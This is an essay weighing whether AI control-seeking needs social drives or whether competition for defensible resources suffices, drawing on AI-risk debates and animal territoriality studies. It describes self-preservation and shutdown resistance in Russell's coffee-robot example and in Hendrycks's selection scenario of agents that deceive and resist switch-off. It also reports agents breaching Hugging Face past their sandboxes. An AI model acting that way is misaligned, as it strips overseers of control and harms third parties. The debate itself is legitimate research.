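# Does control-seeking require sociality, or is competition for resources enough?

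## What the question asks: control, competition and three meanings of "social"

Control-seeking is acting to gain or keep the ability to decide what happens to resources, to oneself or to others. Much of the literature on artificial intelligence calls it power-seeking. It is a main concern for many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, because a capable system that gained control could leave people with little say over their own future. These researchers disagree about whether such a system would seek control. Some attribute the urge to dominate to the social life of certain animals, including humans. Others reply that solitary animals also fight over food and territory, and that an agent with almost any goal has some use for control.

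Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs AMI Labs, told a conference near Delhi in February 2026 that the human desire for domination comes "from us being social animals" and not from intelligence. He said machines will have this desire only if people hardwire it into them (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). If that is right, engineers could prevent an AI from seeking power by making it non-social, which would mean leaving out the craving for prestige and perhaps also keeping the system away from others it might compete with. Whether this would work depends a good deal on what "non-social" means.

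An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, often over many steps, to bring about some outcome. Engineers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a rule called the reward function scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers don't have to specify the behaviour in advance, so a trained agent can find strategies they never thought of.

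### Three meanings of "social"

Biologists don't agree on how to use the word "social". *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change* (Kowalczyk and Pietrzak, 2026), a review of how animals associate with one another, reports that estimates of the share of mammal species that are solitary range from less than a quarter to over two-thirds, depending on the criteria. The argument about AI mixes up at least three meanings of the word, and whether control-seeking requires sociality can depend on which one is meant.

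An agent may be social because it has social drives, which are built-in motives directed at others, such as wanting status, approval or rank. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, describes the human brain as having its own reward function, in which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. He argues that parts of this function concern other people. For example, we feel good when someone we are attending to seems pleased with us. A social drive need not be friendly, so a craving for rank counts as one. Some creatures seem to compete without being social in this sense. *Physical evidence of direct antagonistic interactions between trematodes in the host gut* describes parasitic flatworms that attack members of their own species inside a host, and few people would say that a flatworm wants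 status. The attacks may leave the attacker with more space and food, but nobody has yet shown whether the victims die or lose their place.

"Social" can also mean living in groups. *Correlated evolution of social organization and lifespan in mammals* classes a species as solitary if its members live alone and rarely forage, rest or travel with others except to mate and raise young. Sea otters count as solitary, although they sometimes gather for a while. Solitary animals in this sense still interact with their own kind, and not always with hostility. Makuya, Pillay and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant mothers*, studied the bush Karoo rat, a South African rodent that mostly lives alone in lodges built of sticks. When the team put neighbouring females together in a neutral arena, the rats hardly fought, and the team never had to separate them, though it had expected to do so regularly. But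 when the team set a caged neighbour 30 centimetres from a female's own lodge, the resident often charged the cage, more so if the neighbour was unrelated. Makuya and colleagues suspect that she was protecting her young more than her food. Striped mice, which live in groups, were highly aggressive towards unrelated mice in similar experiments at the same site. So an animal can defend a place without being social in this sense, and a group-living species can be more aggressive than a solitary one.

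The loosest meaning of "social" is sharing a world with other agents whose actions matter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gave the standard example in a 2019 exchange with LeCun and others, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. In his toy model, a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human has some small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred or wish for power. The robot has no social drives and belongs to no group, so it seeks control without being social under the meanings that require social drives or a group. Under the loosest meaning, its control-seeking does depend on sociality, because without the human there would be nobody to switch off.

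The phrase "non-social AI" has the same ambiguity. It can mean an agent that lacks social drives but works among people and other programs, or an agent that has no contact with other agents at all. Russell's robot lacks social drives, but this does not help the human in the model.

### Control over things and control over others

An agent can seek control over things, such as food, computing power or the conditions of its own survival. It can also seek control over others, including where they go, what they may use and whether they can interfere. An animal that stores food for the winter controls the food without controlling other animals. When there isn't enough of a resource for everyone, controlling it also means controlling others' access to it.

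Ecologists distinguish two ways of competing for a limited resource. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* (Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst, 2016) illustrates them with squirrels. In exploitative competition, squirrels leave fewer nuts for one another by eating them, without interacting directly. In interference competition, they actively keep one another from the nuts, for instance by guarding the most productive trees. If one large squirrel hoards most of the crop, a bigger crop mostly enlarges its hoard and may not help the others. That squirrel then controls what the others eat, even though it wanted only nuts.

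The step from things to others is not automatic. It depends partly on the resource. Users can share a divisible resource by taking it at different times or places, whereas an indivisible one tends to bring a direct fight, as *Resource competition and technological diversity* points out. Crowding matters as well. Holdridge and colleagues raised *Colpidium*, a single-celled organism from the water in pitcher plants, in small tubes at several starting densities and two levels of food. After 72 hours they measured how far each population had grown, and fitted the results to a standard formula for feeding:

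f(R, C) = aRCᵐ / (1 + ahRCᵐ)

Here f is the rate at which one consumer feeds, R is the amount of food, C is the density of consumers, a is how readily they find and attack food, and h is the time they need to handle it. The exponent m measures interference. When m is 0, Cᵐ equals 1, so feeding depends on the food alone and competition is purely exploitative. When m is −1, RCᵐ becomes R/C, the food available per consumer, and Holdridge and colleagues treat this as competition entirely by interference. In the tubes, m fell from an average of −0.24 at low density to −1.03 at high density, and the food level had no detectable effect on m.

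Organisms without a nervous system, then, can interfere with one another more as they crowd together, without any social drive. But this is limited evidence about control-seeking. Holdridge and colleagues inferred the interference from growth rates, and density accounted for only about 28 percent of the variation in m. More importantly, they think the cells interfere passively, by bumping into each other while searching and by forming mats over the surfaces where bacteria collect. Ecologists often count such accidents as interference, but a cell that blocks another by accident is not acting to gain anything. The kind of interference relevant to control-seeking is exclusion, which means keeping others from a resource by force, threat or barrier.

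Exclusion is also less than dominance, a lasting relation in which one individual regularly gets its way over another. A squirrel that chases all strangers from its tree excludes them. It dominates a particular neighbour if that neighbour gives way whenever the two meet. The distinction matters in the AI debate because LeCun mostly talks about domination, while his critics mostly talk about control. A machine could shut people out of a resource very effectively without forming anything like a rank order with them.

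### Final and instrumental goals

An agent may want control as a final goal, for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, because control helps it achieve a final goal. In a note in *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns to explain why "drive" is a misleading word for instrumental goals. People file their taxes because not filing would bring trouble and get in the way of things they care about, but nobody would normally say that they have a drive to do it.

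The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Humans often seem to value their own survival for itself. An artificial agent might not, but it could still have a reason to keep running if its goal lies in the future and it can do more to achieve that goal by being around. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It would need to stay switched on until it had finished counting, even if it had none of the group loyalty or concern for reputation that an intelligent social species might have evolved.

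Control over others can also be either a final or an instrumental goal. As a final goal, it is a social drive more or less by definition, because an agent that wants rank for its own sake wants a particular relation to others. As an instrumental goal, it requires no attitude to others beyond recognizing that they are in the way. The two should also differ in how long they last. LeCun objected to Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, its interest in self-preservation disappears and anyone can turn it off. That seems correct for coffee, but when a goal has no natural end, such as making as much money as possible, the instrumental reason does not end either.

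The two motives can look alike from the outside. When a male animal drives off rivals, we can't tell by watching whether it only wants mates or also finds winning rewarding in itself.

### What would count as an answer

If control-seeking requires sociality, then sociality is a necessary condition, and control-seeking never occurs without it. If competition for resources is enough, then competition is a sufficient condition, and control-seeking occurs wherever there is competition. Both claims could be false, so disproving one would not prove the other.

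One solitary species that seeks control is enough to refute the claim that control-seeking requires sociality, even if many other solitary species live peaceably. A solitary species that does not seek control, which is how LeCun describes orangutans, is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, because something other than being solitary may explain this, such as a lack of anything worth fighting over.

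How much a counterexample refutes again depends on the meaning of "social". A solitary animal that excludes its rivals shows that control-seeking does not require living in groups. To show that control-seeking does not require social drives, the animal would also have to lack such drives. That is harder to establish, since solitary animals still meet, signal and mate, and may well have motives directed at one another. If "social" means sharing a world with others, no animal can be a counterexample for control over others, because without a shared world there would be no others to control. The only open question in that case is whether an agent that is truly alone would still seek control over things.

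A solitary species that seeks control also doesn't show that competition is always enough. *Colpidium* at low density is evidence against that claim, since those cells competed for food mostly by eating it rather than by controlling access to it. Anyone who argues that competition is enough has to say which kind, and ecologists usually do so through economic defendability, the condition that an organism gains more from defending a resource than it loses by doing so.

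Another difference between animals and machines is that animals evolved. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. A solitary animal is non-social in one respect, but evolution has shaped it to survive and reproduce as thoroughly as it has shaped a wolf. If the animal seeks control, that history could be the cause, and an agent that never evolved might not seek it. Formal models and simulated learners help here because they have no such history. Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, help less. They did not evolve, but they learned largely by imitating text written by humans, a very social species, and Byrnes thinks they have picked up some human social behaviour that way.

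There are five competing views on how to fill these gaps. LeCun and Zador hold that the drive to dominate comes from instincts that evolution gave to social animals, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. A view from behavioural ecology is that competition for a resource worth defending is enough to produce exclusion, whether or not the competitors are social. Bostrom and Russell hold that almost any final goal gives a capable agent instrumental reasons to seek survival, resources and control. This thesis is called instrumental convergence, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more qualified form of it. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent may find power useful and still not pursue it, least of all to a catastrophic degree. Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view to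 LeCun, holding that social drives are a large part of what keeps most humans from seeking power ruthlessly, so an AI without them would lack that restraint.

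## The view that domination comes from social and survival instincts

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published a short essay in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They find the confusion understandable, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and leave more offspring.

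Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is a capacity for learning things and using them to reach a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals get their basic goals from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into them as instincts. The impulse to dominate others grows out of these instincts.
3. AI systems never went through natural selection.
4. So an AI will have no impulse to dominate unless somebody builds it in.

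LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Many of their opponents would accept this. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and he still expects a capable machine to seek power. The disagreement is mainly about the step to 4, which follows only if a motive to dominate has to come from evolution or a designer. Russell offers his coffee-fetching robot as an example of another source, since it takes control only because that helps it fetch the coffee.

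### Elephants and orangutans

In the Scientific American essay, LeCun and Zador speculate that if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance. They write that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy or a matriarch. Male elephants live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

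These examples are decent evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce dominance. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, yet the males are the ones that fight for rank. But the examples don't support the idea that sociality is the cause. Female elephants are more social than males and less inclined to dominate, and male orangutans fight even though they live alone. In both species, sex predicts fighting better than sociality does.

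Testosterone is also an incomplete explanation. Machines have no hormones, so if testosterone fully explained the drive to dominate, we could stop worrying about machines that want to dominate. But LeCun and Zador also say that male elephants fight because winning decides who mates. Testosterone may be the mechanism that makes a male fight, while the shortage of mates is why fighting benefits him. A machine without hormones could still end up in a situation where fighting benefits it.

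Sociality plays little part in the essay. The subtitle attributes the impulse to dominate to a survival instinct, which solitary animals also have. The claim that the drive belongs to social species comes mostly from LeCun's own remarks elsewhere. According to AiPT!'s *‘Teach Your Robots Well’*, he was already arguing at a 2018 World Science Festival panel in New York that orangutans show no desire to conquer because they are not social animals.

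### Are instrumental drives weak?

When LeCun posted the essay online, critics replied with the argument from instrumental convergence. Most of his answers concerned safeguards that engineers could add, but he also gave a more general one. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked what else could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't dominate.

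LeCun seems to reason that an orangutan, which has goals such as eating and mating, is clever enough to see at least some of the advantages of controlling others. If these advantages strongly motivated animals, orangutans would dominate one another even without a special instinct for it. He thinks they don't, which would mean that the advantages motivate them only weakly and that domination in chimpanzees or humans comes mostly from instinct.

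An instrumental motive can be weaker than an instinct and still shape a great deal of behaviour. Many people know that exercise would help them live longer and still don't exercise, whereas few forget to eat. But LeCun's own example of an instrumental motive is the wish to avoid punishment, which gives people a reason not to steal, and most people do obey most laws. He expects machines to be much easier to control than people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.

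The comparison may also not carry over from animals to machines. Hunger, fear or tiredness can stop an orangutan from carrying out a plan. Russell's robot has only the objective of fetching the coffee, and staying switched on is useful only to the extent that it improves the robot's chance of doing so. LeCun's claim is therefore reassuring only if engineers give the machine other motives that can override its plan.

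Zador argued instead that attacking people is usually a bad plan, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore these risks could simply shield its off switch. Zador compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. His argument is about the drawbacks of attacking, and it doesn't require instrumental motives to be weak. It also does little to address worries about control, since a robot that nobody can switch off already has a good deal of it.

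LeCun's claim is easier to test than most in this debate because it can be checked against living animals. If he is right, species without a social instinct for dominance should rarely try to control others, even when control would benefit them. Orangutans are a poor test. LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that they have no drive to dominate "because it's completely useless to them". If so, they have no instrumental reason to dominate, and their peacefulness can't show that instrumental reasons are weak. A fair test needs a solitary animal that would gain from controlling others and can tell that it would.

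If such animals do keep rivals away, LeCun could reply that evolution gave them a separate instinct for it. That reply would preserve his claim about instrumental drives, but it would also mean that the urge to control others is not limited to social species. Artificial agents have inherited no instincts, so they allow a cleaner test.

### Hierarchy, status and prestige

In a 2023 post, LeCun argued that humans will remain the "apex species" even after machines become more intelligent. He wrote that evolution gave some people a drive to dominate because it made humans a social species with a hierarchy. He expects people to design AI to be like a brilliant employee who doesn't want the boss's job. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a further reason, that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans. This reason concerns competition rather than social instincts, and it may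 not hold for long, since AI systems need electricity and hardware that people could use for other things.

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he tied the desire to dominate to species that are both social and hierarchical. The female elephants, which are social but have no clear hierarchy, are therefore not a counterexample. This also makes the claim less informative, since we would expect hierarchical species to contain individuals who want to dominate. Its implication that animals outside such hierarchies lack this desire could still be false.

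LeCun went further in March 2024, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the desire to dominate, submit or otherwise gain status is specific to social species. Futurism quotes a post in which he predicts that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". By his own account a drive to submit is social, so he is proposing to choose a machine's social drives rather than leave them out.

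In a talk near Delhi, which Synapse's *LLMs are dumb. Superintelligence won’t arrive by scaling them up* (2026) dates to 21 February 2026, he put more weight on status. ThePrint reports that he blamed social animals "who crave prestige". Domination is presumably one way to get prestige, which is worth having only to someone who cares what others think or can use their good opinion. A machine that didn't care would lack one reason to dominate, though it might have others.

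In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them. He may well be right that no urge to dominate was involved, but his critics never thought an AI needed such an urge to take control of things it shouldn't. If he is right, the agents broke into another company's systems simply in the course of a task, which is close to what Russell had warned about. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", but how easily engineers can prevent them remains in dispute.

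### Blaming natural selection instead

The philosopher Maarten Boudry also expects machines to lack a will to dominate, but he gives sociality no special role. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, first published in February 2025, he argues that natural selection is so competitive that it tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive. Altruism can evolve under certain conditions, such as among relatives, but he thinks most organisms would destroy their rivals if they could get away with it.

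Boudry uses farm animals to show how hard such drives are to breed out. Breeders have spent thousands of years making cattle, sheep and pigs far more docile than their wild ancestors, but the animals still fight for their lives when someone tries to slaughter them. An AI has no wild ancestors, so on this view it has no such instinct for engineers to remove.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that "goal" means different things for evolved creatures and for programs. An evolved creature has drives that stay the same across situations and belong to a self that wants to go on existing, while a program has narrow targets that depend on the context. He writes that if nobody asks current systems anything, they will just sit there. That is true of a chatbot between questions, but it applies less to an agent in the middle of a long task, which already has a target and may find things in its way.

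The 2019 essay arguably belongs with this version. Boudry and Friederich (2024) cite it in *The Selfish Machine?* as an example of the argument that machines will not want to dominate because natural selection did not produce them. That argument fits the essay's subtitle better than LeCun's later remarks about social species do.

If the drive to dominate comes from social life, as LeCun argues, solitary species should mostly lack it. If it comes from natural selection, as Boudry argues, a leopard should be about as ready as a wolf to drive off a rival when the risk is low, because evolution shaped both to survive and reproduce. A solitary animal that regularly excludes its rivals is therefore evidence against LeCun's view and roughly fits Boudry's.

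Both versions predict that a machine will lack the drive by default, but they differ on what could create it. LeCun warns against building in a craving for rank, while Boudry warns against letting AI systems copy themselves and compete without human control. An engineer who followed only LeCun's advice could remove every social drive and still end up with selfish machines if they then competed in this way.

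### Could competition between developers select for selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thinks natural selection probably still applies to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds.

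Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend any harm. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a shorter restatement of the argument, adds the example of viruses that evolve new surface proteins to get past a body's defences. Viruses have no social drives, so this kind of selfishness doesn't require them.

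Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will tend to do better. Other companies then copy it or fall behind. After many rounds of this, agents that deceive people, gather influence and resist being switched off become common, although nobody set out to build them. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will outcompete them. If Hendrycks is right, such agents could spread even if LeCun is correct that nobody will hardwire a desire for domination.

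Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes in a population and makes no mention of genes. Its standard form is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term averages the differences between individuals and their own copies (Δz), giving more weight to individuals that leave more copies. If z is selfishness, Hendrycks is in effect claiming that the covariance is positive for AI. Whether it is depends on who decides what gets copied, which the equation doesn't specify.

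Boudry and Friederich point out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek because people kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. For these breeds, the covariance is negative. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, but drawing a conclusion that holds only when selection is blind. They consider today's AI systems domesticated because humans still choose which ones to develop and release. Engineers also change each new version on purpose, which affects the last term of the equation. LeCun made a cruder form of the same argument when he told TIME that nobody would buy an AI with a built-in goal to dominate.

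I think it fair to put the weakness of this reply down to what buyers can observe.

Breeders can select only against selfishness they notice, and Hendrycks observes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the aims came from. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but the aims could also come from instrumental reasoning, which their paper doesn't cover. They also accept that a domesticated AI might not be safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could do the same with AI.

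Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), a response to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than the paper suggests, but he doesn't dispute the danger. If AI systems began copying themselves unsupervised and competing for computing time and money, he and Friederich would expect much the same result as Hendrycks, and none of the three thinks the systems would need social instincts first.

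## The view that competition for defensible resources is enough

Boudry and Hendrycks both think competition can produce selfish behaviour without social instincts, but neither says much about which kinds of competition do so. Behavioural ecologists, who study how an animal's surroundings shape its behaviour, have worked on that question since the 1960s. They began by trying to explain why some bird species defend large territories while others defend only a nest. Even closely related species can differ sharply, so no single purpose of territory seemed to fit them all.

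Jerram Brown, in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), proposed that two conditions together explain most of this variety. The first is competition, which for Brown exists whenever there is less of something than would be best for all the animals using it. The second is economic defendability. The losses that the gain must exceed include time, energy, missed opportunities and risk of injury. We can write the condition as an inequality:

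E − S > D

E is what the animal gets from having the resource to itself, S is what it gets from sharing the resource, and D is what it loses by keeping others out. Even if a territory produces far more food than the animal loses by defending it, the territory may not be worth defending if the animal would have eaten nearly as well by sharing. Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre (2001), in *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food*, therefore compare defence with what the animal would gain from a non-aggressive strategy.

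None of these terms refers to rank, approval or membership of a group. Rivals matter only because they eat the food and take effort to remove. Brown also rejected the idea that territories evolved to keep a population from growing too large. If a trait helped every member of the population equally, animals with it would leave no more offspring than animals without it, and it wouldn't spread.

Two of Brown's examples, each a bird that defends one resource but not another, show why competition alone is not enough. Brandt's cormorants nest in colonies on the Pacific coast and catch all their food at sea, where no bird could hold a feeding area. Brown argued that they would never evolve feeding territories, however fierce the competition for fish became, but they defend the few feet around their nests. Sage grouse could perhaps defend food for their chicks, but there is plenty of it, so the effort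 would be wasted. The males instead fight, sometimes bloodily, over small display plots where females come to mate. In one study, the dominant males obtained 74 percent of 174 matings.

### Why defence pays only between two thresholds

Suppose that food in an area becomes steadily more abundant while the number of rivals stays the same. When food is very sparse, an animal needs a large area to feed itself. Defending that area would take constant patrolling and save little food, because intruders would find little to eat, so the animal does better to wander. As food becomes denser, a small area holds enough to live on, and intruders can take a good deal of it. Above a lower threshold, defence becomes worth the effort. If food keeps increasing, the animal eventually gets almost all it can use even with others feeding beside it, so S approaches E. Beyond an upper threshold, the small remaining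 gain no longer justifies the effort of defence.

Oldfield, Harris and Hofmann (2015), in *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway*, describe the same pattern for the number of competitors. An animal with few competitors rarely has anyone to exclude. If there are very many, driving them all off isn't worthwhile, and the animal may give up its territory and join a group.

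Golden-winged sunbirds, which feed on nectar in Kenya, give the upper threshold some numbers. In their best-known study, Frank Gill and Larry Wolf found that territories were worth keeping when nectar was low but not when it was high, as Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, recounts. In a later paper, Gill and Wolf, in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), fitted a curve to the foraging of males:

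T = 44.27 / x^0.58

T is the percentage of time a male spends foraging, and x is the average nectar per flower in microlitres (millionths of a litre). At 1 microlitre the male forages for about 44 percent of the time, and at 2 microlitres for about 30 percent. An increase from 4 to 5 microlitres reduces foraging time by less than 3 percentage points. Chasing rivals away leaves more nectar in the flowers, which helps a bird a lot when its flowers hold little nectar but makes very little difference when they already hold plenty.

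In 1975, a wet year, males obtained an average of 2.7 microlitres per visit from undefended flowers. Gill and Wolf calculated that defended flowers would have had to yield 4.0 microlitres to justify spending 2 percent of the time on defence, and 5.5 to justify 3 percent. With no competitors, the flowers would have yielded about 4.4. Defence would therefore have brought a net loss or at best a small gain, and the males mostly didn't defend flowers. On occasional days when undefended flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, some males held territories.

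The lower threshold may be visible too. In the dry year of 1973, some males defended flowers strongly, but those whose yield fell below 2 microlitres soon abandoned their territories. Territorial males lost about 8 percent of their nectar to competitors, while non-territorial males lost at least 36 percent. That gap is probably not an accurate measure of the effect of defence, since most of the territorial data came from 1973 and most of the non-territorial data from 1975.

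When food is clumped, an animal can watch a small, dense patch from one perch, so defence becomes worthwhile at a lower total amount of food and stays worthwhile at a higher one. But a dense patch may also attract many intruders. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, expect defence to peak when food is moderately clumped as well as moderately abundant. It is less clear how strongly richer food attracts intruders. According to Eberhard and Ewald (1994), earlier experiments found a weak effect or none, while a more recent one found a strong effect.

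More intruders affect both sides of the inequality. They would eat more if nobody stopped them, which makes exclusion more valuable, but they also take more time to chase. Because an animal's time is limited, defense eventually stops being worthwhile. Rousseu and colleagues followed tagged hummingbirds at 45 feeders spread over 44 hectares in Quebec. Males that concentrated on one feeder kept other males away from it. When there were more competitors or the nectar was sweeter, others visited the feeder more, although neither change measurably weakened the males' ability to drive rivals off. Evidently, an animal can defend a resource just as hard but control less of it.

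These factors needn't matter equally. In *Threshold model of feeding territoriality and test with a Hawaiian honeycreeper* (1976), Carpenter and MacMillen compared the nectar available to territorial and non-territorial honeycreepers with the energy the birds needed. They concluded that nectar production had more effect than intruders or flower spacing on whether birds set up territories.

### Changing the food instead of the animal

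Most of this evidence comes from watching birds that already live in different places or at different times. Goldberg and colleagues were able to change the food. Zenaida doves on Barbados usually feed alone or in pairs and defend territories all year. At a harbour 9 kilometres from one such population, where trucks and mills spill grain at unpredictable places and times, the same species feeds in flocks of up to 120 with little fighting.

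The team put out 40 millilitres of seed at a time at six harbour sites, spread over a square either 8 centimetres or 6 metres across. In some periods they put it out at two o'clock every day, and in others at irregular times on only some days. The doves were most aggressive when the food was both clumped and predictable. Neither clumping nor predictability made a clear difference without the other.

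A flock of doves that usually feeds peacefully became aggressive within days because the food had become worth defending. This is good evidence that the resource matters, since the doves' species, home and habit of flocking stayed the same. It doesn't prove that individual doves changed their behavior, because the team couldn't track individuals, and more aggressive doves may have taken over the better patches.

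### One hummingbird's nectar

Boyden (1978), in *Territorial Defense Against Hummingbirds and Insects by Tropical Hummingbirds*, examined in much finer detail what territorial defence required of a single rufous-tailed hummingbird in the Panama Canal Zone. The bird defended seven flowering bushes in a space 8 metres long, 4 metres wide and 3 metres high. Two people with stopwatches recorded its behaviour for nearly 12 hours, mostly in the mornings, over three days in June 1974.

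The bushes had 104 flower heads, each with about 66 fresh flowers, and at dawn each flower held about 1.5 microlitres of nectar. That comes to 10,296 microlitres. At about 1.174 calories per microlitre, the territory held roughly 12,087 calories. (These are small calories, a thousand of which make one Calorie on a food label.) Dividing the cost of an average chase by 1.174 gives the amount of stolen nectar that would repay it:

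| | Hummingbirds | Large bees |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 599 | 226 |
| Visitors chased | 588 (98%) | 131 (58%) |
| Cost of an average chase | 2.16 calories | 0.75 calories |
| Nectar that repays a chase | 1.84 microlitres | 0.64 microlitres |
| Most nectar one visitor could carry | 684 microlitres | 100 microlitres |
| Chases in which the bird called | 433 (74%) | 5 (4%) |

A defender recovers the energy it spends on a chase if it saves the nectar of one and a quarter flowers from a hummingbird, or less than half a flower from a bee. A hummingbird that filled its crop would take about 803 calories, so the defender would still recover its energy if only one chase in about 370 prevented a full meal. For bees the figure is about one in 156. These margins are wide enough that the estimates could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion.

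Altogether, the bird used about 1,370 calories on chases, or 30 percent of the 4,565 it used while Boyden was watching. Boyden judged the territory worth defending because 4,565 is much less than 12,087, the stock at a single dawn. But the 4,565 calories cover 10.3 hours spread over three days, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If the bird kept up the same pace for 12 hours of daylight and then rested for 12 hours, it would have used about 6,600 calories a day, which is still only a little over half the dawn stock.

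This shows that the bird could get enough energy from its territory to defend it. Whether it got more by defending than it would have by sharing depends on how much the intruders would have eaten, which Boyden couldn't measure. But if hummingbirds had filled just 5 percent of their crops on each visit, they would have removed two-thirds of three days' nectar. Many of the visits were probably by the same few birds coming back, so a chase may have kept an intruder away only briefly, but even that could have been worth the energy it took.

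The bees are the study's most interesting evidence on sociality, because the defending hummingbird kept them from the flowers even though it had no social relation with them and no rank or approval to gain from them. A hummingbird intruder, by contrast, is a possible mate or a rival for mates. The defender treated the two differently, so it wasn't simply mistaking bees for other birds. It usually called as it chased hummingbirds but almost never called at bees, which Boyden says cannot hear. It also drove bees less than a metre on average, against more than 5 metres for hummingbirds, and mostly left bees alone while hummingbirds were invading.

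Size seems to have mattered more than kinship. The bird chased all three large butterflies that landed on its flowers but none of the 41 small butterflies or 16 small bees, which could take less nectar. It also tolerated some larger hummingbirds of dominant species, presumably because it couldn't have won a fight. Boyden watched another hummingbird, a white-vented plumeleteer, for three hours at a different site. It chased 36 visitors, 33 of them insects.

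But the detailed accounts cover one bird on three days, in one patch of unusually busy flowers. Boyden also estimated the bird's energy use from published measurements of hummingbird metabolism instead of measuring it directly. The study shows that excluding competitors can gain an animal more energy than it uses, and that the exclusion can extend to other kinds of animal, but not how often either happens.

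### Fighting and restraint in the Hawk-Dove game

Nearly all of Boyden's intruders fled. If they had fought back, defence would have taken far more effort. The best course for one animal therefore depends on what the others do. The inequality doesn't account for this because it treats D as fixed. Biologists study this dependence with the Hawk-Dove game, a simple model in which two equal competitors of the same species meet over a resource and each follows one of two strategies. A Hawk is willing to fight and risk injury, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove.

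Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through a case in which the resource is worth 2 and an injury costs 10. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, so each gets −4 on average. The payoffs to an animal are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Playing Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of Doves, everyone gets 1. A lone Hawk among them gets 2 every time, so Hawks spread. As they become more common, they meet one another more often and are injured more often. Let p be the share of Hawks. A Hawk then gets −4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 6p, on average, and a Dove gets 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.2. Hawks do better than Doves when p is below 0.2 and worse when it is above, so the population settles at 20 percent Hawks.

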